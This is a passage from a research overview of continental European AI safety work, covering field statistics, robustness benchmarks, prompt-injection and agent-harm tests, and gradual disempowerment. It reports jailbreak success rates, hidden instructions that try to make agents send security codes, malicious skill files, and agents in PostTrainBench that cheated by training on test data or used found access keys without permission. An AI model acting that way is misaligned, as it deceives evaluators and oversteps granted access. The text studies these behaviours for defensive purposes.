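| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1% |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1% |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 1% |
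| Five smaller topics | 27 | 1% |

Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Robustness and red-teaming together still make up a quarter of the papers, so the groups in Zurich and Saarbrücken that began in computer security are working on a central part of the field. Papers on the Prague group's subject, systems with many interacting agents, are rare everywhere. The count may understate this work because it excludes forum posts and preprints, and theoretical work may be harder to publish at machine-learning conferences.

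Three-quarters of the safety papers date from 2025 and 2026, after the period ETO covers, so the country totals leave out much of the recent work on language models and agents. They better reflect Germany's record in older kinds of safety research.

### Growth from outside the safety organisations

The team behind the conference count also searched the full texts for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. About 600 of roughly 2,300 papers had such a link, either through an author's employer or in the acknowledgements. The change over time is more striking:

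| Year | Papers with a link | Papers without one |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5 | 4 |
| 2026 | 150 | 804 |

The number of papers with no link to the listed organisations or funders grew by 800, while the number with a link grew by 145, so about 85% of the growth came from outside the list. The team estimates that it missed around 10% of the links to organisations, which is too few to change the result. The list itself is a bigger source of uncertainty, because a university group missing from it counts as outside however much alignment research the group does.

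Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, far more than any other philanthropic funder. The Long-Term Future Fund appears in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8. Those 120 papers are only about 5% of the total, so Open Philanthropy did not directly fund most of this research, though it may have encouraged some of the rest indirectly, for example by paying for a supervisor's training.

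The mentoring programme MATS led the most papers (48), followed by the Montreal institute Mila (46) and Google DeepMind (42). The team did not publish a breakdown by country, so the growth outside dedicated organisations could include a great deal of work from continental universities or come mainly from the United States and China.

### Three organisations out of 70

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts people instead of papers. Its author looked for safety organisations with Google and an AI research tool, visited their websites, and estimated how many people at each worked full-time on safety. The total, about 600 technical staff, was twice the author's estimate for 2022. The numbers for individual organisations are rough. The list gave CHAI in Berkeley 10 technical staff, but a researcher there said it had about 18.

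The list does not give locations. At least three of the 70 technical organisations are on the continent:

- GoodAI in Prague, with 5 people;
- ACS, also in Prague, with 5;
- Lakera, an AI security company from Zurich, with 3.

That makes 13 people, or about 2% of the total. This count could be too high, since GoodAI may no longer belong on the list given its founder's current focus. It could also be too low, since some organisations have staff in several countries, and counting one more with 30 people as continental would more than triple it.

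Continental Europe does much better on the post's other list, which covers policy, governance and advocacy. The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models, is listed with 50 people, more than any other organisation. SaferAI and CeSIA bring the continental total to 69, about 14% of the roughly 500 people listed. CeSIA appears only on this list, under "advocacy", although it also does technical research.

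### Why Germany ranks high with so few safety organisations

A professor in Munich who publishes ten papers on robustness adds ten to Germany's total in ETO's count, but may add nothing to the workforce estimate. Neither the Technical University of Munich nor Bosch is on the workforce list, though each has dozens or hundreds of articles in ETO's count. In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute has 50 technical staff on the list, nearly four times as many as the three continental organisations together. The institute was founded in 2023, so its researchers had less than two years to add to ETO's British total.

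The German groups with "safety" in their names also started too late to explain Germany's high rank. Two of the three groups in Tübingen started after the period ETO covered, and the third started only in 2023, as did the group in Stuttgart. Most of the 2,588 articles must have come from other researchers in universities and companies.

The Foresight Institute wrote in *Jessica Pu Wang*, a profile of the founder of Safe AI Germany, that before 2026 Germany "lacked a dedicated home for AI safety talent and research". This is wrong if it refers to research groups, which Stuttgart and Tübingen already had, but more plausible if it refers to national organisations that recruit and train people to work on catastrophic risks. Safe AI Germany began as one in January 2026 and had 69 applications for 22 places in its first mentoring round.

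Government decisions can change a workforce count quickly. Germany has announced an AI safety institute, which LawAI says will assess the risks and opportunities of advanced models for the country. If it hired 50 technical staff, the number the list gives for the British institute, the continental total would rise from 13 to 63 before the new institute published any papers.

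## The research itself: robustness, misuse and the testing of agents

Much of the technical safety research in Tübingen, Lausanne, Zurich and Saarbrücken grew out of work on how tiny changes to a picture can fool an image classifier. From 2017, researchers in these cities built tools to measure this weakness and found that many published defences did not work. When language models began to read web pages and send emails, some of the same researchers measured a similar weakness in them.

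### Training for the worst case

Ordinary training keeps a classifier's average error low on a set of example pictures, but an attacker does not choose average pictures. Adversarial robustness has a standard formula, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out at MIT:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

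In this formula, x is a picture, y is its correct label, and θ is the set of numbers the model learns in training. L is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker adds a change δ to the picture, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner part of the formula picks the most damaging change for each picture, E averages the resulting loss over all pictures, and the outer part picks the model with the lowest average. In the most common test, on a collection of small pictures called CIFAR-10, the attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

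A toy example shows how this changes what a model learns. Suppose a picture has one bold pixel with a value of 0.5 and 100 faint pixels of 0.02 each, all evidence for the correct label. Model A uses only the bold pixel, while model B adds up the faint ones. Each model labels the picture correctly if its total is above zero. The loss is 1 minus the total, or zero if the total is above 1. The attacker can shift every pixel by up to 0.03.

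| Model | Total, clean picture | Loss | Total, worst case | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (bold pixel) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.03 = 0.47 | 0.53 |
| B (faint pixels) | 100 × 0.02 = 2 | 0 | 2 − 100 × 0.03 = −1 | 2 |

Ordinary training would select B, which has no loss on the clean picture. Training for the worst case would select A, because 100 tiny changes together are enough to make B fail. But A ignores evidence that would be useful whenever nobody is attacking.

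### Why defences looked better than they were

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model labels correctly whatever allowed change the attacker makes. Nobody can try every change, so researchers run an attack and count the pictures on which it fails. That count is only an upper limit:

true robust accuracy ≤ share of pictures that survive the attack

A vulnerable model looks robust against a weak attack, and the people who tested a defence had usually invented it.

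Researchers in Tübingen released an early remedy in 2017, a software package described in *Foolbox v0.8.0*. It collected most published attacks so that anyone could run several of them, and it automatically tuned each one to find the smallest change that fools a model. On that measure, model A in the toy example scores 0.5 and model B only 0.02.

Having the attacks available did not solve the problem. Two years later, Nicholas Carlini, Wieland Brendel of Tübingen and others published a set of guidelines, *On evaluating adversarial robustness*, in which they wrote that "most papers that propose defenses are quickly shown to be incorrect". Croce and Hein (2020), also in Tübingen, wrote in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* that even papers that tried to follow the guidelines could get the evaluation wrong. They identified three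 causes.

The standard attack refines its change to the picture in small steps, and it can stall if researchers choose a bad step size. Most papers also used only this kind of attack, which may miss weaknesses that another kind would find.

The remaining cause is that the attack can lose its signal, the direction in which the loss rises, when the model is extremely confident. Suppose a model scores the correct label 5 and the only other label 3, which gives the correct label a probability of 88%. If the designer multiplies both scores by 1,000, every decision stays the same, but the computer rounds the probability to 100% and the signal to zero. The attack then fails, though the model is as easy to fool as before. Croce and Hein replaced the usual loss with a ratio of differences between scores, in which the factor of 1,000 cancels out.

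Croce and Hein's tool, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn and needs no manual settings. It tries each attack only on the images that withstood the previous ones. Croce and Hein, in Tübingen, had developed one of the four with Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion in Lausanne. They used AutoAttack to retest more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but one case they found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%.

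### A public ranking and its price

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), at Tübingen, EPFL and Princeton, used AutoAttack as the basis for *RobustBench*, a public ranking of models by robustness. The organisers test every entry themselves. They exclude models that give an attack no signal to follow, that answer partly at random, or that run a search before each answer, because such features often hinder attacks without making a model much more robust. These rules could exclude a good defence that uses randomness, but Croce and colleagues accepted this because they thought a reliable ranking mattered more than an open one. Outsiders can also submit results from stronger attacks, and the ranking then shows the lower figure.

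The best model from Mądry and colleagues correctly labelled 46% of CIFAR-10 pictures under attack. By 2021, the top entry in RobustBench had reached 66.56%, and the best model in the catalogue that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined reached 75.28%. This is real progress, but after nine years the best listed model still mislabels about a quarter of these small pictures under attack.

Bunzel, who works in Darmstadt, also measured the loss of accuracy on unattacked pictures that the toy example predicts. The most robust CIFAR-10 model labels 93.6% of these pictures correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. On the standard CIFAR-10 test, Bunzel could match 96 robust models with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design, and the robust models are on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate. On CIFAR-100, which has more kinds of object, the loss is 17.5 points,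 or 14.0 counting only exact matches of design.

### Checking the attack instead of the defence

RobustBench cannot help with the defences it excludes. For these, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a way to find out whether an attack is strong enough to trust. Zimmermann and Brendel were in Tübingen, and their co-authors Carlini and Florian Tramèr were at Google. The test plants a weakness and checks whether the attack finds it:

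1. Take a picture and keep every layer of the defended model except the last.
2. Make many altered copies of the picture, some well within the allowed limit and some exactly at it.
3. Train a new last layer to put the copies at the limit in a different class from the rest.
4. Run the original attack on this altered model.

Every picture now has at least one allowed change that switches the model's answer. If the attack cannot find it, the attack's failure against the real defence is little evidence that the defence works. Zimmermann and colleagues compare this to checking a mathematical proof, which a reader can reject by finding a bad line, without disproving the theorem.

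The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed. One attack found the planted weakness in only 4% of pictures. After the team corrected a mistake in the attack's code and ran it for longer, it found the weakness every time. The improved attack also cut the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less. Another defence was supposed to detect manipulated pictures, but the original attack did not account for the detector. An attack that accounted for it reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

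The result of 11 out of 13 is evidence that the test can detect bad evaluations. It is not an error rate for the whole field, because other researchers had already broken most of these defences before the team chose them. The test also missed two bad evaluations, including one in which the researchers had used a sound attack wrongly. They aimed it at the model's own answer instead of the correct one, so on some pictures it corrected the model's mistakes.

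### From pictures to instructions

The formula for robustness needs a set S of allowed changes, and language has no obvious choice of S. Shifting a colour value by 8 leaves a picture looking the same to a person. In text, one extra word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while an extra paragraph may leave a request unchanged. In his talk in Tübingen, Andriushchenko listed as an open question what a meaningful guarantee for a language model would look like.

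The benchmarks carried over more easily than the mathematics. JailbreakBench, described in its subtitle as an "open robustness benchmark", dates from 2024 and tests attempts to make chatbots ignore their safety training. Its 12 authors include RobustBench's four lead authors, along with Flammarion and Tramèr. They kept the shared, public test because the old problem had returned in chatbots, which may resist one weak attack and still be easy to fool.

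Researchers in Saarbrücken came to language models through computer security. In *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues identified indirect prompt injection, the risk that a model follows instructions hidden in outside text. They used principles from computer security to classify the dangers, and demonstrated them on their own applications and on Microsoft's Bing Chat. Such demonstrations show that an attack can work, but designers also need to know how often it works to compare defences.

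### AgentDojo: instructions hidden in someone else's text

At ETH Zurich, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, supplied that measurement for agents that use tools. Debenedetti was one of the lead authors of RobustBench, and Tramèr heads the group. They built four simulated settings and gave each a list of ordinary jobs and a list of attacker's goals. A user might ask how many appointments there are today, for example, while hidden text tries to make the agent send a security code to a stranger. Every job in a setting meets every goal:

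| Setting | User's jobs | Attacker's goals | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack messages | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

After each run, a program checks what changed in the simulated world, such as whether an email went out. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a language model as the judge, because hidden text that fooled the agent might fool the judge too. They report three figures: the share of jobs an agent completes when there is no attack, the share of test cases in which it completes the job correctly despite an attack, and the share in which the attacker gets what they want.

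The 2024 models completed less than 66% of the tasks even when nobody attacked them. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in about 48% of cases overall and in 92% of the Slack cases, where much of what the agent reads comes from outside. More capable models were often easier to attack. Weaker ones failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's, so a low attack success rate can be a sign that the model is incompetent.

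One simple defence, which makes the agent choose its tools before it reads any outside text, reduced the attacker's success rate to 7.5%. If the job is to summarise emails, the agent chooses only the tool for reading them, so hidden text cannot make it send one. This doesn't help when the job requires the same tools as the attack, as in 17% of the test cases. It also fails if the agent cannot know in advance which tools it will need. A separate program for detecting hidden instructions raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer jobs.

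The history of image classifiers influenced the benchmark's design. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that "it is extremely easy to build non-robust defenses that thwart any specific attack", so they let others add new attacks. Others have since extended the benchmark, which had more than 900 test cases by June 2026, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran it on 13 models from six providers. The success rates above are for 2024 models and are a poor guide to current agents.

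Swiss public money supported AgentDojo, although the problem it studies is not specific to Switzerland. Its two lead authors had funding from the Swiss National Science Foundation and from armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement agency. The test tasks include booking hotels in London and Paris and using American office software.

### AgentHarm: when the user is the attacker

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when the user asks for something criminal, whereas in AgentDojo the user is innocent. Most of the team worked at the security company Gray Swan AI or the UK AI Security Institute. Its link to continental Europe was Andriushchenko, who was also at EPFL.

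The team wrote 110 tasks by hand in 11 categories, including fraud, harassment and cybercrime. Versions with fewer details or with a hint bring the total to 440. Each task requires two to eight different simulated tools and has a harmless counterpart. For example, the counterpart of ordering a fake passport is reporting a lost passport to a consulate.

A chatbot test can simply record whether the model refuses. AgentHarm also checks how well the agent does the task, because an agent that complies but fails is less dangerous than one that succeeds. For the passport task, the checks cover whether the agent used all the necessary tools in the right order and sent a suitable email to the right address. Most checks use fixed rules, and a language model judges only narrow points, such as whether the email is on topic. An agent that passes some of the checks gets partial credit.

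The table shows the average score on harmful tasks and the share of tasks that the model refused. The jailbreak was a standard text originally written for chatbots.

| Model | Harm score, plain request | Refused | Harm score, with jailbreak | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 85.2% | 68.7% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.7% | 78.5% | 56.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 48.9% | 72.7% | 13.6% |
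| Mistral Large 2 | 82.2% | 1.1% | 80.5% | 0.0% |

The jailbroken models remained competent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks it did not refuse, almost the same as its 82% on the harmless versions. Mistral's model rarely refused even without a jailbreak. Because simulated tools make the tasks easier than real crime, the scores measure willingness to help and some basic skill, not whether an agent could carry out a serious attack. These models are also several generations old.

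One pass through AgentHarm's public tasks with GPT-4o cost between $1 and $4, which any university can afford. Testing finished models is therefore a natural speciality for academics who cannot train them, wherever they work. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Anthropic have also used benchmarks that Andriushchenko co-wrote, according to the Foresight Institute's profile of him.

### OS-Harm and harm that nobody asked for

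OS-Harm, a 2025 benchmark by Kuntz and colleagues that Andriushchenko lists among his own work, moved the tests to agents that operate a whole computer desktop. *OSGuard* (2026) describes the three kinds of harm in OS-Harm as deliberate misuse, prompt injection and misbehaviour by the model. AgentHarm also tests for misuse, and AgentDojo for prompt injection. In the misbehaviour cases, the user's request is harmless and no attacker is involved.

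Later benchmarks have concentrated on harmless requests. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) adopted OS-Harm's categories but used only innocent instructions in its 300 tasks. The danger lies in the agent's environment or in the consequences of its actions, as when an agent forwards a document without noticing that it contains passwords. Most agents acted harmfully in more than 90% of tasks. The reported rate was 73.0% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet working alone and 92.7% for the same model in a multi-agent system.

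OSGuard argues that many earlier tests made the harm too obvious. *SEAM* (2026) hides it further, so that an agent can detect hazards such as allergies and bad drug interactions only by combining two facts that are each harmless alone. An agent fails such a test by doing what the user said and missing what the user would obviously have wanted, not by giving in to someone with bad intentions.

### Testing the guards in Paris

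CeSIA's BELLS project tests safeguards, the separate programs that check a language model's inputs and outputs. In *BELLS* (2024), Diego Dorn and colleagues proposed one type of test for well-known failures, another for emerging failures, and a third for future kinds of system. They built an example of the third type from records of agents that behaved well or badly in text-based games.

In results that CeSIA published later, every safeguard detected less than 34.2% of the jailbreaks in at least one collection. CeSIA concluded that safeguards often fail in situations their makers had not anticipated in training. Buyers also need to know how often a safeguard raises false alarms, because one that blocked everything would catch every jailbreak. AgentDojo's overcautious detector shows the harm false alarms can do. The project's successor, *BELLS-O* (2026), is about such operational trade-offs.

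### Tübingen in 2026

Many agents now accept "skills", files of instructions that a user can install to teach the agent a new job. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) asked in *Skill-Inject* what happens if a skill's author is dishonest. AgentDojo's defences can treat any instruction in an email as suspicious, but a skill file consists entirely of instructions, so the agent has to tell good ones from bad ones.

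The benchmark uses 23 skills and 202 test cases, each pairing a job with a planted instruction. The instruction is plainly harmful in 76 cases. In the other 126, whether it is harmful depends on the context, which the team sets by giving the agent a written policy. For example, copying files to an outside server is correct if the policy approves that server as a backup and a security failure if the policy forbids it. An agent that refuses everything would therefore fail whenever the policy allows the action. Attacks succeeded up to 80% of the time, even with frontier models, and some agents leaked or destroyed data. Schmotz and colleagues doubt that larger models or better filters will solve the problem, and they recommend systems that decide what an agent may do in a given context.

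The four authors include Luca Beurer-Kellner, who had worked on AgentDojo in Zurich, Abdelnabi, who had worked on the Saarbrücken paper, and Andriushchenko, who had worked on RobustBench in Lausanne. Their choice of problem came from those projects and a new product feature, and had little to do with Tübingen. Researchers in all these cities, both inside and outside the EU, took up closely related problems and used each other's tools.

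*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), from the same institute, tests whether AI agents can do AI research. The team gave agents a raw language model, one powerful chip and ten hours, and told them to train the model to do well on a particular test. With four raw models and seven tests, each agent faced 28 assignments. A full set cost up to about $840 in computing time, plus $600 to $750 in fees for the best agent.

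The overall score gives each test a weight:

weight = 1 ÷ (score of the company's finished model − score of the raw model)

The gap is 27.5 points on a competition mathematics test and 83.5 points on a test of calling software functions, so a point gained in mathematics counts about three times as much as one gained in calling functions.

The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the raw models and 51.1% for the companies' finished versions. Much of the agent's gain may have been superficial, because the raw models reached 18.1% without any training when their prompts included a few worked examples. But agents sometimes beat the companies on narrow targets. One trained a small Google model to 89% on function calling, while Google's finished version scored 67%. Progress was also fast, as a model released in September 2025 had scored 9.9%. By November 2026 *TrainExplorer*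 (2026) was using the benchmark with newer agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the March results are out of date.

Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, submitting a finished model they had downloaded, or using access keys they came across to generate training data without permission. Nobody had attacked these agents or asked them to do harm. This is reward hacking, one of the five problems on the 2016 agenda. Matthias Bethge, who had worked on the car detector in the snow, co-authored the benchmark in which it appeared.

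### Is resistance to attackers a form of alignment?

One view is that most of the work from RobustBench to AgentHarm is security research, and that Europe has contributed much less to alignment than its list of benchmarks suggests. An agent that orders a fake passport is doing what its user intends. Making it refuse protects other people and carries out its designers' wishes, but an agent that refused to help any criminal could still pursue goals that nobody gave it.

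Both problems arguably depend on how training generalises, meaning what a model does in situations its training did not cover. Companies train models to refuse harmful requests in conversation. Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that this training does not fully carry over to agents, which would explain why many of them helped with crimes without any jailbreak. CeSIA's safeguards failed in a similar way on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

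Models can also generalize too broadly from their training. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model on one narrow task can make it misbehave in many unrelated ways, even without an attacker. This effect is known as emergent misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, mostly from Andriushchenko's group, presented research on it at the ICML conference in 2026. Researchers would learn something about both security and alignment by finding out why models generalize refusals too narrowly and bad behavior too broadly.

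Training for the worst case has a limit, because its formula requires y, the correct answer. Everyone can agree that a picture shows a cat. But if an AI system does work that people cannot check, nobody can supply y, and training against a stronger attack does not help. Skill-Inject is an intermediate case, because the right answer depends on the situation but a written policy can still state it.

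Another difficulty is that a model may behave well because it recognises a test. Researchers attacking image classifiers never had to allow for this. The AI Safety and Alignment Group in Tübingen now publishes data on whether agents know they are being evaluated, whether they seek resources or influence as a means to other goals, and whether they sabotage their work. These questions come from research on loss of control, and RobustBench had no equivalent.

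## The research itself: many interacting AI systems and their effects on society

Most of the benchmarks from Zurich, Lausanne and Tübingen test one agent at a time. An agent could pass them all and still contribute to harm once millions of copies do work that people used to do. Researchers in Prague, and a collaboration between Zurich, Tübingen and Toronto, study harms that arise when many people and AI systems interact. Few others appear to, since only about 2% of safety papers at the leading machine-learning conferences are about interacting agents.

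### Losing influence without a takeover

When the Prague group announced itself in 2022, it planned to study worlds with many AI systems, none strong enough to take over. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their future in such a world, even if AI improves slowly and no system tries to seize power. The paper uses "alignment" more broadly than most researchers do, calling an economy or government aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want.

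Kulveit and colleagues begin with why institutions serve people at all. Citizens steer institutions on purpose by voting, striking or boycotting a company, but the researchers think it may matter more that institutions cannot run without people. A café sells coffee because its customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody needs their work. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at about 60% of economic output for more than a century. Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator's guards can refuse an order. Ideas need people to believe them and pass them on, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them.

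AI could remove this dependence in stages:

1. AI becomes cheaper or better than people at most work, and firms that keep their staff lose business to firms that don't.
2. Households earn less from work, so companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want.
3. The state collects more of its taxes from AI profits and hands more of its own work to AI. It then has less reason to educate its citizens or to listen to them.
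4. AI systems write, select and pass on more of the culture, so an idea can spread without doing anything for people.
5. Those who gain power in one area use it in the others, for example when AI companies lobby against regulation.
6. People can no longer command resources or influence decisions, and in the worst case they cannot secure food or energy.

Nobody has seen a state that doesn't need its people, so the evidence is indirect. Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that rely on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on taxpayers and can more easily ignore them. Their cultural example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and other companies' models can now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

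This scenario can unfold even if every AI system does what its user wants. A company asks its AI to cut costs, a ministry asks for faster decisions, and a lonely person asks for a companion. Tests for misbehaviour like those in AgentHarm would detect nothing wrong. Competition creates pressure to use AI in these ways, because a company or country that holds back loses ground to one that does not.

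### Would people let it happen, and would it be bad?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that healthy institutions may not correct unhealthy ones, because influence runs in both directions. Governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments, but companies can also influence both. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to shape laws and attitudes. A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens come to depend on a government that no longer depends on them.

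The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks why society could not deal with the problems as they emerge. One reason is that the early signs may be misleading. Kulveit and colleagues sketch a simple model in which wages rise during the first phase of automation and collapse before it is complete. By then, strikes and votes may have lost much of their force. This could happen, but it depends on timing that nobody can yet measure, and a slow transition would leave more time to react.

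According to a guess in the post, such outcomes are ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Kulveit and colleagues call the risk substantial but do not give a number. The post also suggests that refusing to hand decisions to aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish and incompetent. Whether it would be a mistake depends largely on what "aligned" means. An AI that does what its owner asks would help a company replace its workers faster, and the argument for gradual disempowerment requires only this kind of AI. An AI that looked after humanity's long-term interests might instead help repair the institutions.

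In a comment on the forum post where Kulveit (2025) introduced the paper, Matthew Barnett asked whether a peaceful loss of human power might even be good. The aristocracy lost influence in the industrial revolution, and few people regret it. The paper cites the argument that English landowners lost power in that period although they began with most of the wealth, so owning shares in AI companies might not protect people for long. The comparison is reassuring only up to a point, because the landowners lost out to other people, in an economy that still needed human work and could give their descendants jobs.

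In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences in Prague, objects that the scenario leaves out society's ability to fight back. Every feedback loop in it makes matters worse, and none slows the process down. Jedlička also argues that fear of powerful AI could cause serious social conflict before such AI exists, just as customers who fear that a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but mostly to explain how it could fail, for example because AI surveillance lets a state stop a protest before it starts. They also think people can still intervene. The disagreement is mainly about whether people will organise while employers and governments still need them.

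### Do language models prefer text written by language models?

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of popular culture that people make, and the complexity of new laws. The Prague group, with partners in Germany and elsewhere, had already run a narrower experiment on whether an AI that chooses between two offers puts the human seller at a disadvantage (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025, *AI–AI bias*).

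They collected human descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five language models then wrote their own versions. For products, the models worked from a list of facts taken from the human description, and for papers, from the full text. For films, they had only the title and year, so the facts in the two summaries could differ. Each model then chose between two offers, one with the human text and one with the machine text, and saw every pair in both orders. Both texts described the same item, so neither offer was for a better product.

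The models might prefer machine-written advertisements because they are better written, rather than because of bias. To test this, Laurito and colleagues gave human research assistants the same choice without telling them who had written each advertisement.

| Item | Writer of the machine text | People who chose it | Models that chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
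| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

For GPT-4's product descriptions, the gap between how often models and people chose the AI text is 53 percentage points, which is hard to explain by better writing. For its texts about papers and films, which people also liked, the gap is only 12 to 17 points. The human sample was also small, with 13 assistants in all and six for each kind of item. They could answer "no preference", and *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), the earlier version of the paper, counted those answers in the human total. Excluding them raises the share of people's choices that went to GPT-3.5's product descriptions from 29% to 34%. That hardly affects the result for products, but a similar correction would matter more where the gap is small.

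Many models also tend to pick whichever text comes first, which can hide a preference. Suppose a model takes the first text 80% of the time without regard to content, and otherwise prefers the machine text nine times out of ten. Over both orders, it would choose the machine text in

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 58% of cases

The result looks like a slight preference, though the model chooses machine text 90% of the time whenever it pays attention to the content.

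The 2024 version had the subtitle "Large Language Models Favor Their Own Generated Content". *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) used the counts from 21,828 valid choices to test whether models favour their own text in particular. On average, a model chose its own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than predicted from the text's general appeal and the chooser's habits, a difference that could easily be chance. The test would probably have detected an effect of 3.4 points or more. The main finding held up, since all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. The models seem to share a taste for model-written text, which can explain the finding without favouritism towards their own writing.

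If AI buyers share a taste in prose, that may be worse for a human seller than favouritism, because every AI buyer would mark down the same plain advertisement. Laurito and colleagues call the likely result a "gate tax", meaning that people would have to pay for a good language model to be judged fairly. They cannot tell whether the models mark down human prose itself or react to signs of class or nationality in it. The experiment is also limited evidence of gradual disempowerment, because it shows how older models choose between short texts, and a company could train a newer one to choose differently.

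### Five agents share a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), from the collaboration between Zurich, Tübingen and Toronto, introduced GovSim, a simulation that tests whether a small society of five agents can survive while sharing a resource that grows back. All five agents run on the same language model, according to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025).

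In one version the agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches in private, learn what everyone took, and then talk. The remaining fish double in number, up to the limit of 100. If fewer than five tons remain, the stock collapses for good. With h tons in the lake, the group can take x tons without shrinking the stock if

2 × (h − x) ≥ h, which means x ≤ h / 2

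With a full lake, that is 50 tons, or 10 for each agent. Suppose that each agent tries to take 12 every month instead:

| Month | Fish at the start | Sustainable catch per agent | Actual catch per agent | Fish left | After doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 12 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 8 | 12 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 4 | 8 (all that is left) | 0 | 0 |

If each agent takes two tons a month more than the sustainable 10, the lake's fish run out in three months and each agent ends up with 32 tons. At 10 tons a month, each would have 120 tons after a year. Even a selfish agent should prefer that, although it would do better still by overfishing while the others held back.

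Two other versions, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic. Piatti and colleagues ran each of the three versions five times per model. A model's survival rate is the share of its 15 runs in which the resource lasted 12 months.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived | Average gain per agent (maximum 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 | 9.3 | 66.0 |
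| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 15 | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 of 15 | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 of 15 | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 | 3.9 | 31.5 |
| Eight others | 0 | 1.0 to 1.8 | 20.0 to 24.0 |

Only five of these 13 models ever lasted the year. A gain of 20 means the agents used up all 100 units in the first month.

When the team stopped the better models from talking to each other, overuse rose by about 22%. The team also let four GPT-4o agents settle into a routine for three months, then added a fifth that pursued only its own profit. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, and the catches became much less equal, though in some runs the other agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

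The most effective change was adding a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Groups then survived four months longer on average. Piatti and colleagues connect this to "universalization", the moral habit of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. But the sentence also included the sustainable amount, so the agents didn't have to calculate it, and the test cannot show how much of the improvement came from moral reasoning and how much from having the answer.

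Much of the failure may be due to poor arithmetic. When the team asked models to choose a catch on their own, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time, and the models that did best on such questions also survived longest in the game. The collapses are therefore weak evidence that the agents were greedy, since they may not have foreseen them. Better models could foresee a collapse without being any more cooperative. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and a society of copies of one model may behave differently from a mixed one. Others have since built on the game. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) uses it to study agents that govern themselves.

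### Seven ways AI could weaken democratic institutions

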